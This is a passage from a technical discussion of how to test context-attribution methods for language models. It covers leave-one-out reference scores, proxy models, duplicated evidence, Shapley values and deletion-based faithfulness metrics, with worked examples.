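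Liu and colleagues could also vary the proxy, the fraction of groups or sources kept, and the combination of methods, while attention, gradients and embeddings each had a single version. Some of the points for Liu and colleagues' methods may therefore be on the front by luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead that extends over several orders of magnitude.

The baselines were also at a disadvantage because the reference scores came from leave-one-out. A proxy model computes the same quantity on a smaller network, whereas attention weights and gradients measure something else. The experiment is good evidence that these methods are the best of those tested for recovering leave-one-out scores with little compute, but it doesn't establish that they are best for every purpose.

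### The exception with Qwen

With Qwen 2.5 72B as the target, the Pareto front was nearly the same as with Llama 70B except at one point. The attention baseline's mAP was about 10 points higher than with Llama, and no AttriBoT method beat it with the same amount of compute. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the baseline did surprisingly well, which is true but doesn't explain why attention tracks leave-one-out scores better in Qwen than in Llama.

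A ten-point difference is far more than chance would normally produce with 1,000 examples. Attention weights are also attractive because they need only one pass through the target model. A tester working with a third family of models can't know in advance whether attention will do as badly as it did with Llama or as well as it did with Qwen. Attention is therefore worth including in any new test, especially since it adds little to the compute needed for the exact reference scores.

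### Longer contexts

Because of the length limits, the experiment can't show how the approximations behave on long contexts. QASPER has the longest contexts in the experiment, averaging about 4,100 tokens. The documents Wang and colleagues used average 10,600 to 18,400 words, depending on the dataset.

The FLOP formulas can be applied to longer contexts with some caution. The estimate of two FLOPs per parameter and token omits the compute needed to compare each token with all earlier ones, which is small for short contexts but grows with the square of context length. The formulas also show that settings chosen for short contexts are poorly suited to long ones. With 400 sources, groups of four and two groups kept, hierarchical attribution is only 4.0 times faster than exact leave-one-out. Groups of 27 would make it 19 times faster, but groups that large are more likely to mix sources with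 opposite effects. TracLLM uses repeated halving, so it doesn't need a single group size. Wang and colleagues estimate from a single output that Shapley values with 20 orderings would take 18 times as long as TracLLM at 40,000 words.

Accuracy is harder to predict. A proxy that keeps 85% of the important sources when it chooses ten from about 41 may keep a smaller share when it chooses ten from 400. Small models may also handle long texts less well than large ones, which would make their scores differ more from the target's. The filters also make the task easier, because every SQuAD question has an answer in the text and many of the questions probably depend on only a few sentences. Summaries and other responses that draw on dozens of sources would be a harder test for any method that discards most of the context early.

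A direct check would take a lot of compute. Computing exact scores for one context with 400 sources of 30 tokens takes 97 times as many FLOPs as for one with 41, so ten such examples would take about as much compute as the entire HotpotQA reference. If the difference in AP between two methods had a standard deviation of 0.25 across examples, as in the earlier calculation, the mean difference estimated from ten examples would be uncertain by at least 0.15 in either direction.

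## Can another model's leave-one-out scores stand in for the target's?

A leave-one-out reference describes one target model. If a tester uses scores from a smaller model instead, mAP measures how well a method recovers the smaller model's important sources, and the smaller model's own scores get a perfect mAP because they are the reference. Testers may want to make this substitution when the target is very large or available only through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns the model's output but not its parameters.

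The tester can limit the cost by computing exact scores only for a sample. An average HotpotQA question takes about 42 passes of some 1,250 tokens each, or roughly 52,000 tokens in total. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-4o. At that price, 200 such questions would cost about $26. A harder obstacle than cost is that an API may not return the probabilities that the formula needs.

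### What an API lets a tester measure

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study from Meta, avoided much of this problem by using questions with a fixed set of answers. Their main dataset, BoolQ, asks true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt they computed

log-odds = log p("true") − log p("false")

and scored each sentence by how much the log-odds fell when they deleted it. This is the leave-one-out score of the response "true" minus that of the response "false". Both come from the probabilities of a single token, which some APIs report.

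The hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model is nearly certain of one answer, the other can drop off the list, leaving the log-odds undefined. Chlenski and colleagues excluded those cases, which removed a median of 25% of the sentences in comparisons involving GPT-4.1. When they filled in an extreme value instead, the median agreement between open and hosted models fell from 0.404 to 0.165. They regard the lower figure as an artefact, but excluding cases isn't neutral either, because it removes the sentences on which the hosted model is most confident.

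Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models don't give users log-probabilities. A tester can estimate them by sampling repeatedly and taking the share of samples in which a token comes next as its probability, as an appendix to *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does. For leave-one-out, this requires a service that lets the tester fix the start of the response. The method works worst for the most important sources. In the *Petrel* example, suppose the whole score of 6.0 for sentence 3 comes from the word "Bergen". Without that sentence, "Bergen" has a probability of at most 1 in 403, so 100 samples would miss it at least 78% of the time. The estimated probability would then be zero and its logarithm undefined. The tester could still label the sentence as important, but couldn't say whether its score was 6 or 10.

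If sampling is also impractical, the remaining option is to compare the text of the new answer with that of the original, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do. This still tests the target model, but the comparison is coarser than a leave-one-out score.

Hosted models can also change. Chlenski and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the same deletions, and the scores correlated at 0.95 between runs. These scores correlated at only 0.89 with those from a run about two months earlier. A reference for a hosted model therefore needs a date, and the tester should collect the responses and the removal scores close together in time.

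### How closely AttriBoT's proxies matched

Liu and colleagues found that, across the sentences of HotpotQA, the 8-billion-parameter proxy's leave-one-out scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with Llama 70B's. The correlation for the 1-billion-parameter proxy was 0.88.

Those proxies belong to the same family as the target. Liu and colleagues also tried Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B as proxies for Llama 70B, and Mistral 7B and Llama 8B as proxies for Qwen 72B. They report that a mismatched proxy can do "somewhat" worse than one trained on the same data as the target or distilled from it (trained to imitate it). They show these results only in plots, so the size of the gap is hard to state. The mismatched results are more relevant to testing a closed model, because there is usually no open model from the same family.

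### Eleven models on the same questions

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models: four Llama, four Qwen, two GPT and one Gemini. They used all 3,270 BoolQ validation questions, which gave 27,516 deletions per model. They measured agreement between two models by r², the squared Pearson correlation, which is the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by a straight-line fit to the other's.

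Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.72 for the log-odds on the full prompts and 0.45 for the effects of deleting sentences, so the models agreed more about answers than about which sentences the answers depended on. Part of that difference comes from pooling questions whose correct answer is "true" with those whose correct answer is "false". Any two competent models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, which raises the correlation even if the models disagree within each group. Among questions whose correct answer is "false", the median r² was almost the same for the log-odds (0.41) and the deletion effects (0.43).

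The deleted sentences came from the question and instructions as well as the passage. Deleting the question pushes most models away from their answers, whatever the passage contains. To measure the agreement this produced, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's scores among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts with the same correct answer and the same two model answers. An r² of 0.175 remained. On passage sentences alone, the shuffle left only 0.017, while the real agreement was 0.404. The models therefore agree about content, but only moderately. Random variation explains little of the gap from perfect agreement, because even the noisiest pair of models could have reached 0.91.

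Similar attention weights are poor evidence that one model's deletion effects can replace another's. Different models' attention to the same text was very similar, with a median r² between 0.86 and 0.90 depending on how the experimenters combined the weights. But an open model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in another model's deletion effects. It was better at predicting the size of an effect regardless of direction, accounting for 12% to 14% of the variation on passage sentences with two of the three ways of combining the weights.

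### Why the two studies differ

Liu and colleagues report r and Chlenski and colleagues report r², which makes the results look further apart or closer together depending on which figures one reads. On a common scale they are:

| Comparison | r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B and 70B, HotpotQA sentences | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama 1B and 70B, HotpotQA sentences | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, BoolQ sentences | 0.91 | 0.83 |
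| Llama 8B and three larger Llamas, BoolQ sentences, median | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| All 55 pairs, BoolQ sentences, median | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| All 55 pairs, BoolQ words, median | 0.41 | 0.17 |

Liu and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores agree between models of very different sizes. On BoolQ, the only pair of models whose scores agree nearly as closely is two versions of the same 70B model.

**Model family** can't explain this. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B appear in both studies. On BoolQ passage sentences, the r² between their leave-one-out scores was 0.57 for the third of prompts where the 8B model relied most on a single sentence, and 0.16 for the rest. Family seems to matter a little within BoolQ, where the median was 0.49 for same-family pairs and 0.44 for others. The same-family figure includes Qwen 0.5B, which agreed poorly with every other model. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a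 sentence refers to, the median was lower within families (0.08) than across them (0.17).

**The size of the deleted unit** can't explain the gap between HotpotQA and BoolQ either, since both headline results are for sentences. Within BoolQ, though, deleting single words instead of sentences lowered the median r² from 0.45 to 0.17. The drop was nearly as large between open models, whose scores are exactly repeatable. The 0.94 on HotpotQA is therefore not evidence that a proxy would work for words.

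A few large effects probably account for part of the gap. A proxy that matched the *Petrel* scores of sentences 3 and 9 but shuffled the ten small scores would have an r² of about 0.99 over all twelve sentences, but about zero over those ten. HotpotQA questions often depend on a few sentences, so large scores may dominate the correlation in the same way. BoolQ gives some direct evidence of this. When Chlenski and colleagues sorted prompts by how strongly Qwen 14B's answer depended on one passage sentence, Qwen's r² with GPT-4o rose from below 0.1 in the lowest third to 0.68 in the highest ninth, which is still well below 0.88.

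**The quantity measured** also differs. Liu and colleagues scored one fixed response with both models, whereas the log-odds compare two possible answers, whichever one each model prefers. Suppose a deletion lowers the probability of "true" from 0.999 to 0.99 and raises that of "false" from 0.001 to 0.01. The log-probability of "true" falls by only 0.009, but the log-odds fall by 2.3. The log-odds can therefore register many changes that would be close to zero in a leave-one-out reference, and those changes may differ between models. Restricting the comparison to questions that both models answered correctly raised the median r² from 0.45 to 0.59, which suggests that scores match better when the models share an answer, but such questions may also be easier.

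The published data can't separate the effect of the fixed response from that of the task, because neither study applied both measures to the same prompts. A direct test would be simple with open models on BoolQ, since the probabilities of "true" and "false" are enough to compute both the log-odds and how much each deletion changes the log-probability of the target's answer.

### When a proxy finds the right sentence

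Chlenski and colleagues found a useful sign of whether to trust a proxy on a single prompt, which a user can't judge from a correlation over thousands of sentences. They call this sign support, and computing it requires only the proxy. Support is the largest drop in the proxy's log-odds for its own answer when any one sentence is deleted from the passage.

Qwen 14B and GPT-4o had the same highest-scoring passage sentence on 82% of the third of prompts with the highest support, and on 47% of the other prompts. On the high-support prompts, random choice would have matched 29% of the time, and choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63%. The results were similar for six hosted models, at 76% to 86% on the high-support prompts and 43% to 53% on the rest.

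Choosing the prompts on which the proxy was most confident did not raise the match for any of the twelve combinations of proxy and target, so the proxy's confidence can't replace support. A model can have high confidence in an answer that doesn't depend on any single sentence.

Support is also less useful for "false" answers. Most high-support prompts were ones the proxy answered "true", where one sentence often states the fact. A "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. The proxy was least useful when the target made a mistake that the proxy did not. When a hosted model and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they shared the top sentence on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts, compared with 40% to 49% when only the hosted model was wrong. A developer trying to find the sentence that misled a model would therefore often get the wrong one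 from a proxy that answered correctly.

### Choosing sources and checking the proxy

Proxies work better for preselection, where the target checks the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this by removing worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts, starting with the least important, for as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, random removal cut 45.9% of the examples, scores from a small Qwen model allowed 55.4%, and GPT-4o's own scores allowed 60.5%. The paper describes the proxy as reaching 91.7% of the performance of GPT-4o's scores. Its gain over random removal was about 65% of the gain from GPT-4o's scores, which is still useful.

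Liu, Yu and colleagues also check each proxy before using it. Their explanations come from LIME and Kernel SHAP, which fit a linear model to a model's outputs on 1,000 altered inputs. For each test input, they measure how accurately the explanation predicts the target's outputs, once for an explanation computed on the proxy (q_proxy) and once for one computed on the target (q_target). They accept the proxy for a task if the mean of

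q_proxy − 0.9 · q_target

is above zero with 99% confidence, using at most 50 inputs. After that, they use the proxy only on inputs where it makes the same prediction as the target, and run the target on the others. The saving for GPT-4o was up to 88%.

Checking for the same prediction makes sense given Chlenski and colleagues' findings about errors. They also found that pairs of models with similar predictions tended to have similar deletion effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs, so comparing predictions is a way to choose among candidate proxies that takes little compute. But passing the accuracy test doesn't show that the proxy ranks sources correctly. If few alterations change the target's answer, explanations with different rankings can all predict its outputs well. The test can also take 50,000 calls to the target, so it relies on the target outputs that a proxy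 reference would leave out.

Using a proxy as the reference would penalise accurate methods. If Qwen 14B supplied the reference for GPT-4o, a method that always found GPT-4o's top sentence would be marked wrong on 18% of the high-support prompts and 53% of the rest. A method that ranked sentences as Qwen does would score higher. The tester should therefore compute the target's removal scores on a sample of the same task, with sources of the same size, and report the proxy's recall of the outliers on that sample.

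Agreement with human labels can't show whether a proxy's scores match the target's. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) used an open Qwen model to explain the answers of GPT-4o mini, a closed model. On 50 questions with hand-labelled words, their method had an AUC of 0.56, against 0.43 for a method that queried GPT-4o mini itself. Their method therefore agreed better with the people who labelled the words. But they didn't compare the proxy's scores with GPT-4o mini's own removal scores, so we don't know whether the two models relied on the same words.

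## When is a leave-one-out score itself a poor reference?

Exact scores from the right target model can still be a poor reference. They are computed by removing one source at a time, so they don't capture effects that appear only when several are removed together. They also depend on what the model could have written from memory and on how the tester removes text and divides up the context and the response.

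### Duplicated evidence

Suppose sentence 12 of the *Petrel* context repeats sentence 9's statement that the ship sailed from Bergen. With the full context, the answer has a log-probability of −2.0. Deleting either sentence alone leaves it at −2.0, but deleting both lowers it to −7.0. Each sentence therefore scores zero, although together they score 5.0. Only sentence 3 would then count as important in the reference, and a method that ranked the two Bergen sentences first and second and sentence 3 third would get an average precision of 0.33.

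Such copies are common in long documents. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched documents for copies of a fact outside the place a benchmark's annotators had marked. They found copies for 19.5% of questions in their test sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs, and for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports in a larger sample. A language model identified the copies, and two people who checked some of its annotations found that it had missed several, so the overall rate may be closer to 30%.

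Yuan and colleagues also tested how copies affect removal scores. When they covered only the marked location in inputs that contained a copy, 76% to 94% of the correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. Between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when one location was covered but became wrong when all of them were. These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model. They also reflect only whether an answer was right or wrong, and a log-probability can fall a long way before an answer becomes wrong.

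Zero is arguably the correct score, since the model can answer without sentence 9 while sentence 12 is there. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) bases its method on this view, crediting a source only with what the rest of the context can't supply, so redundant copies get no credit. This is reasonable for someone who wants to delete one sentence, but someone who deletes every low-scoring sentence would lose both copies, and the answer with them.

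Yuan and colleagues resolve this by separating three questions. Removing one region shows whether the answer needs that region, and removing all copies of the fact shows whether the answer depends on the fact. No combination of removals shows which copy the model read, because a model that read only sentence 9 and a model that read only sentence 12 could respond to every deletion in the same way.

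The remedy is to remove copies as a group. Testing every pair of 41 sentences takes 820 more passes, which is feasible for a small sample, but removing two copies at a time misses a fact that appears three times. Testing every triple takes 10,660. Searching for copies first is more practical. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the marked region, look for matching passages, and check whether each one established the same fact. Masking the passages it accepted reduced surviving answers 78% as much as masking all the annotated copies. The search found only about half of the pages with copies, so a low score after group removal may still mean that a copy was missed.

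A tester who has grouped the copies should also score the ranking differently. One option is to count each fact once, at the rank of its first copy, and ignore later copies. Yuan and colleagues made a similar correction to the citation scores of 91 published systems. Among the 65 better systems, this reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs. One system rose from 20th to 4th, largely because the original score had penalised it for citing a single copy where others cited several.

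If all the evidence for an answer appears twice, no source gets a distinctly high leave-one-out score, and the example may drop out of the test. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern in DocAttriBench, a benchmark that uses masking to choose the correct regions. It kept 68% of the single-page questions without a second copy of the evidence but 37% of those with one. They didn't have the filtering records, so they present this as an association.

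### Joint evidence

Joint evidence has the opposite effect, and the separate scores add up to more than the joint loss. For sentences 3 and 9 in the original *Petrel* context, the separate scores total 11.0, while the joint loss is 6.5.

This does less harm to a ranking. Both sentences matter and both rank at the top, so average precision counts them correctly. The scores mislead only readers who take them as shares of credit.

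A tester can detect both problems by subtracting the two separate scores from the effect of removing the pair:

interaction = effect of removing both − score of the first − score of the second

The two copies give 5.0 − 0 − 0 = 5.0, and the joint pair gives 6.5 − 6.0 − 5.0 = −4.5. A value near zero means the two sources act independently, so their leave-one-out scores can safely be added.

### Shapley values

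Shapley values divide the credit among the sources. If we add the sources to an empty context one at a time, a source's Shapley value is how much adding it raises the response's log-probability, averaged over all possible orders.

For two sources there are only two orders. The table treats the other ten sentences as always present and measures everything from the log-probability with neither source:

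| | First source only | Second source only | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies (sentences 9 and 12) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Joint evidence (sentences 3 and 9) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 and 5.0 | 3.75 and 2.75 |

Sentence 3, for example, adds 1.5 if it is included first and 6.5 − 0.5 = 6.0 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is 3.75. In both rows the values add up to the total effect. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) relies on this property to share revenue among the documents behind a summary. It also relies on two others: documents with equal contributions to every subset receive equal values, and a document that never contributes receives nothing.

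Shapley values therefore fix the zeros and the double counting, but they don't distinguish copies from joint evidence. If sentences 3 and 9 had been useless apart and worth 5.0 together, each would have received 2.5, exactly like the copies. A developer who wants to change the answer needs to know which case applies, because removing just one source works only when the evidence is joint.

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tells the cases apart when a model takes two inputs. It gives the model each input alone and checks whether each answer matches the one the model gives with both. If both match, either input was sufficient. If neither does, the model needed both. The rule works less well for twelve sentences. Sentence 9 alone doesn't tell the model which ship carried the expedition. If sentence 12 repeats sentence 9, then sentence 9 looks unimportant whether the model is given only that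 sentence or all the others.

Duplication also dilutes Shapley values. Suppose the answer gains 5.0 if the context contains sentence 3 and at least one copy of the Bergen sentence, and gains nothing otherwise:

| Copies of the Bergen sentence | Value of sentence 3 | Value of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 0.17 |

With five copies, each copy's value is smaller than the original leave-one-out scores of some irrelevant sentences, so an outlier test would probably miss all five. Yuan and colleagues saw similar dilution in ContextCite, which also averages over many partial contexts. When the input contained a copy, the marked block received about a third of its usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0.

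Overlapping sources can also receive unequal credit. *MaxShapley* assumes that each point in an answer draws on its best supporting source. If one source scores 1.0 for supporting a point and another scores 0.6, the pair is worth 1.0, and the Shapley values are 0.7 and 0.3. This assumption makes exact values quick to compute. But the scores come from prompting a language model to judge how well each source supports each point, so the Shapley values are closer to a measure of support than of influence on the target model.

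With 41 sentences, exact values would take about 2.2 trillion runs of the target model, so testers sample random orders instead. This adds noise that leave-one-out scores don't have. In the case with two copies, a copy contributes only if it arrives after sentence 3 and before the other copy, which happens in one order out of six. With 20 sampled orders, each copy's value of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.42, so sampling noise alone could easily change which sources count as important.

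Shapley values also depend on how the model behaves when most of the context is missing, and Sarpong and Commey describe two common ways to define that behavior. One replaces the absent features with fixed or randomly drawn reference values, and the other averages over the values that normally accompany the features still present. The two definitions agree only if the features are independent. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, acknowledges that independence is unrealistic because documents found for one query tend to overlap. Overlap is also the main reason to prefer Shapley values over leave-one-out, so independence is least likely to hold in the cases where Shapley values are most useful.

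For most tests of context attribution, leave-one-out with group removal is a better reference than Shapley values, because it measures changes to the context the model received and each number corresponds to a deletion that someone can repeat. Shapley values make more sense when the purpose is to divide something, such as payment, and an agreed rule matters more than describing the model.

### When the model already knew the fact

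Suppose that, for the earlier question about Germany's capital, the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with a document that states the answer and 0.97 without it. The document's score is log 0.99 − log 0.97 = 0.02. An equally clear document about an obscure fact would score 3.0 if removing it lowered the probability from 0.99 to 0.05.

As in the earlier pandas example, the low score correctly measures how little the text affects the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that the text doesn't support the output. Shapley values don't help, because the whole context adds only 0.02, which leaves almost nothing to divide among its parts.

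A leave-one-out score near zero doesn't mean the model answered from memory. Memory and the document may each have been enough to produce the answer, and deleting the document doesn't show which one the model used. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tried to find out with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. When both memory and the context could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If the probe is right, a document can score close to zero even though the model read the answer from it. Trinh and colleagues treat passages with low leave-one-out scores as already known. That rule would also mislabel a new fact that the context states twice, because deleting either copy leaves the other.

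*Cited but Unused* tests where an answer comes from by changing the retrieved text instead of deleting it. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages and ask the question again. They label the claim as coming from the context if the model repeats the false number, and from memory if it repeats the original. In one test, the changed passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that year. In another, they put the start of the Seljuk Empire in 1866, but the model still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages.

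Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory by this definition. The rate depends heavily on how the dates are substituted. An earlier version left passage titles unchanged, so the model could still read the true year there, and correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen 2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. For the same model, moving a date by two to five years gave a rate of 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. The test therefore partly measures whether the model rejects an implausible date, which is often good judgement.

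The experimenters then checked which scores could predict these labels without a second answer. The table gives the average AUC over the six models, where 0.5 is chance:

| Text removed | Part of the response scored | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time, largest effect | Whole sentence | 0.61 |
| All passages together | Whole sentence | 0.67 |
| All passages together | The disputed number only | 0.79 |

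*Cited but Unused* attributes leave-one-out's weak result to deletion. Removing a passage removes its support for every possible answer at once, and the model can often recover the same number from another passage or from memory. That explains the step from 0.61 to 0.67 but not the rest of the gap between the first and last rows, because the method in the last row also deletes text. About two thirds of the gap comes from scoring one number instead of a sentence of roughly a dozen tokens, most of which would be the same whatever the source. The comparison doesn't include a test that deletes single passages and scores only the disputed number, which would show how much of the weakness is due to leave-one-out.

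The 0.79 is also less impressive than it looks, partly because the experimenters knew which number was in dispute. On Qwen 7B, scanning every number in the answer instead lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.67. The score also mostly reflects whether the model knew the fact, rather than whether it used that knowledge. Qwen 7B could produce the number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages on 191 of them (87%). Among those 220 claims, the AUC was only 0.65.

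That 87% is close to the probe's figure, although the two tests have little in common. Together they suggest that models usually follow the context even when they know the answer from memory. The evidence is indirect, because a model that follows a passage contradicting its memory might not rely on one that agrees with it.

A tester can address much of this problem by also recording the response's log-probability with no context, which takes one more pass. If that log-probability is nearly as high as with the full context, low leave-one-out scores are weak evidence about which passages support the answer. To find out whether a passage supports a claim, the tester should compare the two directly.

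### Unnatural inputs

Deleting text can also produce an input unlike anything in the training data. The response may then become less probable because the input is odd rather than because the model has lost information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be for images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the useful information, and most of the original fall happened because the altered images were unlike those the first classifier was trained on.

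Their remedy is to retrain the model after removing the features an attribution method ranks highest. In a small artificial test with 16 features, four of them informative, retraining exposed the worst possible ranking, which had looked fairly good without it. But retraining produces a different model from the one the attribution is meant to explain, and it adds its own noise. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the procedure is persistently biased towards blurry attribution maps. Retraining a large language model this way would take far too much compute.

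Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that for one trained model the cause of a drop isn't ambiguous, because the tester changed the input and that changed the prediction. They think the problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words, then explains it by replacing each word with a mask token that never appeared in training. Every explanation depends on the model's output for that token, which is largely determined by the random starting weights and the training settings rather than the data.

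Hase and colleagues propose training the model on inputs with missing words from the start, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets. This is an option for someone who is building a classifier. A tester who has to explain an existing language model can choose only how to remove the text:

| Operation | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the source | Adds no new content | Shortens the context and can leave a pronoun or list incomplete |
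| Put a mask or blank in its place | Keeps the length and position of the other text | The model may not treat the placeholder as empty |
| Put unrelated text in its place | Keeps the length and can read naturally | The new text may affect the answer |
| Change the fact in it | Tests whether the model follows the source | The model may reject the false fact |

Researchers disagree about whether to remove a word by replacing it with a mask token. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this and claims that it cancels the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, avoid masks for models that generate text one token at a time, because they find that masks lead to degenerate output. Some older models learned to fill in masks during training, but most current language models didn't, so the claim that masks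 cancel meaning and keep the input natural needs to be tested on the particular model.

*OmniTrace* demonstrates such a check by hiding a random passage and measuring how much the response's log-probability falls. Replacing the passage's tokens with their average embedding, the vector that represents a token inside the model, lowered it by 1.70 per response token whichever passage was hidden. Replacing them with blank tokens lowered it by only 0.03. For an eight-token answer about the *Petrel*, the drops would be 13.6 and 0.24, and a drop of 13.6 would obscure even the 6.0 for sentence 3. For video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

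The operation can also change which attribution method looks better. Basu and Chakraborty kept the 20% of tokens that a method ranked highest and removed the rest, either by deleting them or by substituting words from other examples. They then counted how often the result preserved more of the prediction than a random choice of the same size. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rates were:

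| | Deletion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

In the most extreme case, attention was slightly ahead with deletion but far behind with substitution, where it did worse than chance. Changing the operation moved attention's result across the 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 comparisons. Other rankings are more stable. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reran its tests with padding tokens instead of zeroed embeddings, and one of its own methods was still best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

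The most worrying results come from removing 80% or 90% of an input. Deleting one of 41 sentences removes about 2%, and the remaining text usually reads normally, so the objection is weaker against leave-one-out than against Shapley values or any test that keeps only a few sources. The irrelevant sentences also act as a control, because deleting them disrupts the text in the same way. In the original *Petrel* context, the ten minor scores average 0.07, so deleting a sentence can't by itself explain a score of 6.0.

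The control fails for a source whose removal is unusually disruptive. Suppose deleting the second item of a numbered list gives a score of 1.0, but replacing it with an irrelevant item of the same length gives only 0.1. Most of the original score would then come from the gap in the list. Questions and instructions are a more serious case. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, they can receive nearly all the credit. Liu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the question outside the set of sources.

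Deletion is a sensible default for sentences and paragraphs. On a few dozen examples, a tester should also replace each source with unrelated text of the same length and check whether the same sources score highest. If they don't, which sources count as important depends on whether they are deleted or replaced, and the tester should report results for both.

### The size of the sources and of the response

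The division into sources decides which copies and joint pairs a leave-one-out score can detect. Suppose only the two sentences in question affect the answer:

| Two sentences | Sentence scores, added up by paragraph | Paragraph scores |
|---|---|---|
| Joint evidence, same paragraph | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| Joint evidence, different paragraphs | 6.0 and 5.0 | 6.0 and 5.0 |
| Copies, same paragraph | 0 | 5.0 |
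| Copies, different paragraphs | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

When a paragraph states the same information in two sentences, leave-one-out scores the paragraph as important but neither sentence, because the other copy remains when one is removed. Both references are correct, but a method that finds the right paragraph would score well only against the paragraph-level reference.

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores, which suggests that such conflicts are rare in HotpotQA. But HotpotQA makes a high correlation likely, because its questions combine facts from different Wikipedia pages. Joint evidence is therefore normally in different paragraphs, where the two figures agree automatically. The correlation should be lower for texts in which neighbouring sentences depend on each other, such as proofs and step-by-step instructions, or in which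 a paragraph ends by restating its main point. It should also be lower for words within a sentence, since removing any one of several words can destroy the same fact.

A high correlation also doesn't show that the scores reflect all the evidence. In the last row of the table, the sums match the paragraph scores exactly, but neither reflects a fact that the answer depends on.

The choice of response also matters. Suppose an answer makes two claims, and a source raises the log-probability of one by 3.0 and lowers that of the other by 2.8. The source's score for the whole answer is 0.2, which looks negligible, although it strongly affects both claims. Scoring each claim separately, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, reveals both effects. It also comes closer to explaining why the model made a particular statement, which is what people usually want to know. The tester should choose the claims before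 looking at the scores, because a long answer contains many passages and some will favour one method by chance.

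## Do other tests of faithfulness agree with leave-one-out?

Other tests mostly agree with leave-one-out when each important source contributes separately. When sources repeat or depend on one another, the tests can rank the same methods differently. A method can also score higher on a test simply because it computes nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

### Removing the top sources or random subsets

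The top-k drop measures the effect of deleting a method's k highest-ranked sources together. In the *Petrel* context, a method that ranks sentence 3 first and sentence 9 second has a top-1 drop of 6.0 and a top-2 drop of 6.5. The top-2 drop doesn't depend on how the method orders the top two sentences or the other ten.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests the scores of all the sources. The tester draws random subsets of the context and records the probability of the original response with each one. The method's scores give a prediction for each subset:

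predicted effect of a subset = sum of the scores of the sources in it

LDS is the Spearman correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. For example, suppose the tester keeps the ten minor *Petrel* sentences and varies only sentences 3 and 9:

| Kept | Log-probability of the response | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −8.5 | 0 |
| Sentence 9 | −8.0 | 5.0 |
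| Sentence 3 | −7.0 | 6.0 |
| Both | −2.0 | 11.0 |

The subsets are in the same order in both columns, so the LDS is 1. But LDS uses only ranks, so it can't detect the double counting in the scores, which give a joint effect of 11.0 instead of 6.5.

If every subset omits exactly one source, LDS equals the Spearman correlation between the method's scores and the leave-one-out scores. If the subsets are drawn uniformly, each omits about half of the sources, so LDS tests the scores on inputs very different from those used in leave-one-out.

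A deletion curve extends the top-k drop to every value of k. The tester removes sources or words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the model's output after each removal. An insertion curve starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked parts first. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early, and the area under each curve summarises the result. The tester doesn't have to choose k, but much of each curve comes from inputs with most of the text missing, which are the least natural.

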